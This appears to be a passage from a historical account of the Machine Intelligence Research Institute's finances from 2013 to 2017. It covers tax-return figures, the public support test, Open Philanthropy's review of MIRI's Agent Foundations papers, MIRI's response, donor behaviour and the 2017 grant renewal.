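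That statement does not fit the 2013 tax return, which lists contributions of $1,329,419. By that figure, donations without McCaleb's money would have risen by about 41%. But the 2014 and 2015 returns list 2013 contributions as $1,617,844, which makes the rise about 4%. MIRI seems to have revised its records, so its donations probably grew faster in 2013 than the original return suggests.

MIRI's spending rose by 74% in 2015, mainly because it hired more people and spent $309,926 on conferences and meetings, up from $21,066. It ended the year with a surplus of only $6,794.

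Net assets rose in 2015 only because of an accounting adjustment. When MIRI changed its accounting method, it had to add $663,840 to its books in four yearly instalments, and it reported the remaining instalments as a liability although it owed the money to nobody. Without this adjustment, net assets would have fallen by about $95,000, mostly because MIRI's investments lost value. Based on the figures in the table, MIRI's reserves would have lasted 28 months at the end of 2014 and 16 months a year later.

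### The public support test

The 2015 return also contains the public support test for 2011 to 2015, which discounts whatever one donor gave above 2% of total support:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts | $6,161,166 |
| Investment and other income | $940,189 |
| Total support | $7,101,355 |
| Limit per donor (2% of total support) | $142,027 |
| Gifts above the limit | $2,011,664 |
| Public support (gifts minus the part above the limit) | $4,149,502 |
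| Public support fraction | 58.4% |

MIRI passed easily, since it needed only a third. The fraction had been 58.0% in 2013 and 55.8% in 2014.

MIRI still depended heavily on large donors. Only the first $142,027 from each donor counts as public support, and nearly a third of all gift money was above that limit. The full share given by donors who exceeded the limit was larger, because it includes the first $142,027 from each of them. The return does not show their names or how many there were, but five such donors would have given 44% of the total, and ten would have given 56%.

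McCaleb's two gifts account for about $488,000 of the excess, or nearly a quarter. Thiel's dated gifts in these years add $208,000 to $358,000. More than half of the excess therefore came from other donors or from Thiel gifts with no public date.

The test can also make a charity's support look broader than it is. The limit does not apply to grants from other publicly supported charities, so the money from the Future of Life Institute probably counted in full, even though most of it seems to have come from Musk.

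The calculation includes $1,000,268 of investment income for 2012, which looks like a mistake, because ProPublica's figures from that year's return show only $481. With the smaller number, the limit would fall to about $122,000 per donor, and each donor above the old limit would have about $20,000 more discounted. But total support would shrink by a million dollars, so the fraction would rise, to about 65% if ten donors were over the limit.

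## 2016: Open Philanthropy's first grant

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI was for $500,000. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the award to August 2016, and MIRI announced it on 6 September. Karnofsky, who in 2012 had advised donors not to give to the institute, was now Open Philanthropy's executive director. The public writeup of the grant mainly reflects his opinions and those of two programme officers, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey.

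### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, posted on the day of the announcement, that he had gone from a sceptic to an advocate of funding work on AI risk. He gave his reasons at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky had assumed that any important subject would have its experts. Since hardly any computer scientists endorsed the institute's arguments, he thought they probably had good reasons for rejecting them that they had not bothered to explain. His best guess was that they expected advanced AI to be a tool and not an agent.

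Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks MIRI discussed, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing those risks. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky considered very similar to MIRI's. The book attracted a lot of favourable attention, though Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky saw no researcher object that AI could be a tool. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 convinced him that his earlier guess had been wrong. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom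 and MIRI's staff.

Progress in AI also weakened Karnofsky's case for tools. He now thought agents might be easier to build than tools because of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. He had also expected programmers to be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions, but this seemed much less likely with deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

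Most of these changes concern the problem rather than MIRI. Karnofsky thought MIRI had become better run and more focused since 2012, but he did not write that its research had persuaded him.

Several of the people involved had personal ties to MIRI or to one another. Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2015, though the writeup does not list him among the decision-makers. Dewey and Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, had both worked with MIRI. Beckstead, who led the investigation, shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky thought his social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of view. These ties may have made Open Philanthropy more willing to examine MIRI closely, but the resulting review was not flattering.

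### The review

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months. All were part of Agent Foundations, MIRI's main research agenda, which was mathematical work on how a highly reliable AI agent would reason.

Four of the five papers concerned logical uncertainty. In ordinary probability theory, a statement that follows from the axioms must have a probability of 1, and one that contradicts them must have a probability of 0. But a reasoner with limited time often cannot tell which kind a statement is. Before anyone computes a distant digit of pi, for example, it makes sense to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. MIRI wanted a general method for assigning such probabilities. The remaining paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

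Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped produce.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Two outsiders read each of the papers on logical uncertainty, but only one read Fallenstein and Kumar's, because few people had the right background. That makes seven outside reviews, although there were eight outside reviewers. Open Philanthropy does not explain the difference in the writeup.

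MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, called logical induction, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. No outsider reviewed it, but Dewey and Christiano wrote reviews after MIRI presented it to them. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Beckstead asked about management, staffing and the budget. Finally, the three decision-makers and the advisers met for a day to discuss the research.

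### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on Agent Foundations and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research it might fund. It described the second conclusion as particularly tentative. Some advisers thought that solving MIRI's problems could be useful but that progress would be hard. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

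The reviewers generally considered the papers nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and added that a supervised student would be substantially more productive. This comparison covers only the work it reviewed, not everything MIRI's researchers did in those 18 months.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception. Suppose a program may replace itself only after proving that the new version is safe, and the new version must follow the same rule. The program then has to rely on proofs made by a system like itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out the simplest way of doing this, because a consistent logical system that can express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that avoids this problem by adding assumptions.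 To approve a chain of *n* successors, the program assumes that *n* infinite sets of an extremely large kind exist, and each successor needs one fewer. The designers can choose any finite length for the chain.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. One adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but rated it less promising than most safety research because real AI systems would probably rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs. The other adviser considered it about as promising as other proposals in the field.

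Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than they did. His work with MIRI could also have made him more sympathetic.

### MIRI's reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead had asked Soares to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published his guesses about the outside reviewers:

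| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Actual reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Mostly unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Negative |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 25% | 65% | 10% | Favourable |

MIRI had warned that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If so, the poor reviews are only weak evidence against the research. But the favourable review of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper counts against this explanation, since that reviewer recognised good work from the paper alone. Their paper may have been easier to judge because it belonged to an established field with its own standards of difficulty.

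Soares had also expected nobody to find serious technical flaws. One reviewer found gaps in the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* but suspected the authors could repair it with considerable effort. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the authors, posted clarifications.

He agreed that neither this paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method that respects logical relations between statements, so the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a method that learns from patterns, such as how often each digit has appeared in pi so far. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. MIRI published the logical induction paper on 12 September, six days after it announced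 the grant, so the outside reviewers had judged the two earlier papers without seeing the result they led to.

Soares thought the advisers disagreed with MIRI on two points about the relevance of its research. He was more pessimistic than they were about making advanced AI safe without a theory of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI people built first. Logical induction did not settle either question.

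Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum, was not persuaded by its explanations. Commenting on MIRI's appeal for that autumn's drive, he argued that Open Philanthropy had given it an unusually fair hearing. Lewis doubted that MIRI could win over other AI researchers if it could not convince Dewey, who had worked with it before and studied its agenda for 100 hours. Soares accepted part of the blame. Dewey had asked which specific failures an AI system would suffer if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares said he had tried to answer, when he should have explained that MIRI did not choose most of its problems by identifying such failures.

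Soares also said that MIRI had submitted a paper on the grain of truth problem in game theory, which Open Philanthropy left out because it did not meet other criteria. He had given that paper at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, more than any of the four in the table. Christiano had co-written an earlier paper on the same approach, which may be why Open Philanthropy excluded the one MIRI submitted.

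### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about Agent Foundations. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose $500,000 a year as the best signal of its attitude. That amount showed substantial support without meeting all of MIRI's needs, and was similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to give strong academic groups in the field.

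The sum is therefore a poor guide to how much Open Philanthropy valued MIRI's research, which was only one of its reasons for giving. It was unsure of its review, since few people were qualified to judge the work and MIRI had studied the problem for years when almost nobody else did. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could be very valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to support it. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to bring more researchers into the field, and thought MIRI's pessimism about standard approaches to safety was a useful contrast to other groups' views. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second research agenda, based on machine learning, which might turn out better than the first.

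Other reasons had more to do with MIRI's past work. It had written in depth about value alignment, the problem of giving an advanced AI goals that match human values, as early as 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that it deserved some money for this. MIRI had also given early support to two other groups that Open Philanthropy funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and the education programme SPARC. Part of the grant was payment for the time that MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review, in line with GiveWell's practice of making "participation grants". MIRI had put in several times as much effort as charities usually do for such a grant, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more effort. Rewarding past work was a change from Karnofsky's 2012 advice.

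Open Philanthropy still had strong reservations. After a great deal of effort, it remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's research, which was MIRI's core activity. It wasn't confident that MIRI would add much in machine learning, where only Taylor, a recently hired researcher, had much practical experience. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid of being associated with MIRI.

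There was a strong chance of another grant in 2017, but Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To keep its support then, MIRI would probably need a stronger case, and one easier to check, that Agent Foundations was relevant, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new achievement.

### The year's other money

MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest to date and its second-largest single contribution. The largest contribution was presumably McCaleb's $525,000 gift of XRP. Shortly before the grant, Blake Borgeson had given $300,000, more than half of his $510,492 total on MIRI's contributor list as of April 2026.

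In 2016 MIRI replaced its usual summer and winter fundraisers with a single one, which ran from 16 September to 31 October and had a basic target of $750,000. With 12 days left it had raised only $257,000. By the end it had raised $589,248 from 251 donors, an average of about $2,350 each (MIRI 2016). Gifts in November and December made up the shortfall of about $160,000.

ProPublica's copies of the tax returns give the totals for 2016 and for 2017, when Open Philanthropy renewed its support:

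| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $2,277,661 | $5,846,451 |
| Total revenue | $2,358,852 | $5,937,897 |
| Spending | $1,764,736 | $2,123,167 |
| Net assets at year's end | $3,103,359 | $7,646,931 |

MIRI counted all $500,000 in its own estimate of 2016 revenue, so it probably booked the whole grant that year. If so, the grant made up about 22% of MIRI's 2016 contributions. Spending rose by only 7%, because MIRI had doubled its research team in 2015 and, according to MIRI's review of 2016, then slowed its growth. At the 2016 rate of spending, its year-end reserves would have lasted 21 months, up from 16 a year earlier.

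### Did other donors give less?

During the drive, MIRI suspected that the grant had discouraged donors. In late October Soares wrote that gifts were perhaps 35% to 60% of the level expected from past drives. He worried that donors expected Open Philanthropy to take over MIRI's funding, or thought Open Philanthropy wanted them to give less. Lewis suggested that the critical review had made donors less enthusiastic.

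Yudkowsky (2016) also worried that donors had heard of the $500,000 and concluded that MIRI needed less. He wrote this in *What MIRI does, and why*, an e-mail exchange with the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, who had asked about the drive's slow progress. MIRI later said it had decided not to pursue a donation from Epstein.

By November MIRI had another explanation, which was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year. *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) presents this as a guess, weakly supported by MIRI's donor records. The two 2015 drives raised about $960,000 together, with only about $328,000 of that coming in the winter. The 2016 drive raised nearly as much as the summer 2015 drive, so it may have missed just the people who usually gave in winter.

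The year's final figures fit this explanation. MIRI's revenue without the grant was $1.23 million by 11 November and about $1.86 million by the end of the year, assuming that the tax return includes the grant in full. That is within the $1.6 million to $2 million that MIRI had expected from other sources when Open Philanthropy was investigating it. But without Borgeson's gift the figure would be about $1.56 million, just below the range, and it is unclear whether MIRI's forecast had allowed for such a gift.

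A comparison with 2015 has the same weakness. Contributions other than the grant rose by 12%, but without Borgeson's $300,000 they would have fallen by 7%. Some donors may well have given less because of the grant, but there was no large overall drop in giving. The grant may also have encouraged others to give. In December Dewey and Beckstead personally listed MIRI among ten reasonably strong options for individual donors, which would have reassured anyone who thought Open Philanthropy wanted them to stop giving to MIRI.

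The next year is a better test, because Open Philanthropy gave much more. Even if MIRI booked the entire three-year renewal in 2017, its other contributions were about $2.1 million, 18% more than in 2016. MIRI (2017) reported that its drive that winter had passed its highest target. Some of the money came from a separate matching offer of up to $300,000, but MIRI's other donors as a group clearly had not cut their giving when Open Philanthropy increased its own.

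### The renewal of 2017

Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the first grant, and Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It decided sooner than planned, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. It had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the field since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement.

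One favourable review is limited evidence, especially after a long search for reviewers, because a funder that consults more experts is more likely to find an enthusiast. Open Philanthropy did not rely on that review alone. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now had stronger reason to think that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Lewis had bet Carl Shulman, another member of the effective altruism movement, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. He lost, and Shulman had him pay the money to MIRI.

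By April 2026, MIRI's contributor list credited Open Philanthropy with $15,925,143, nearly ten times the Thiel Foundation's total.
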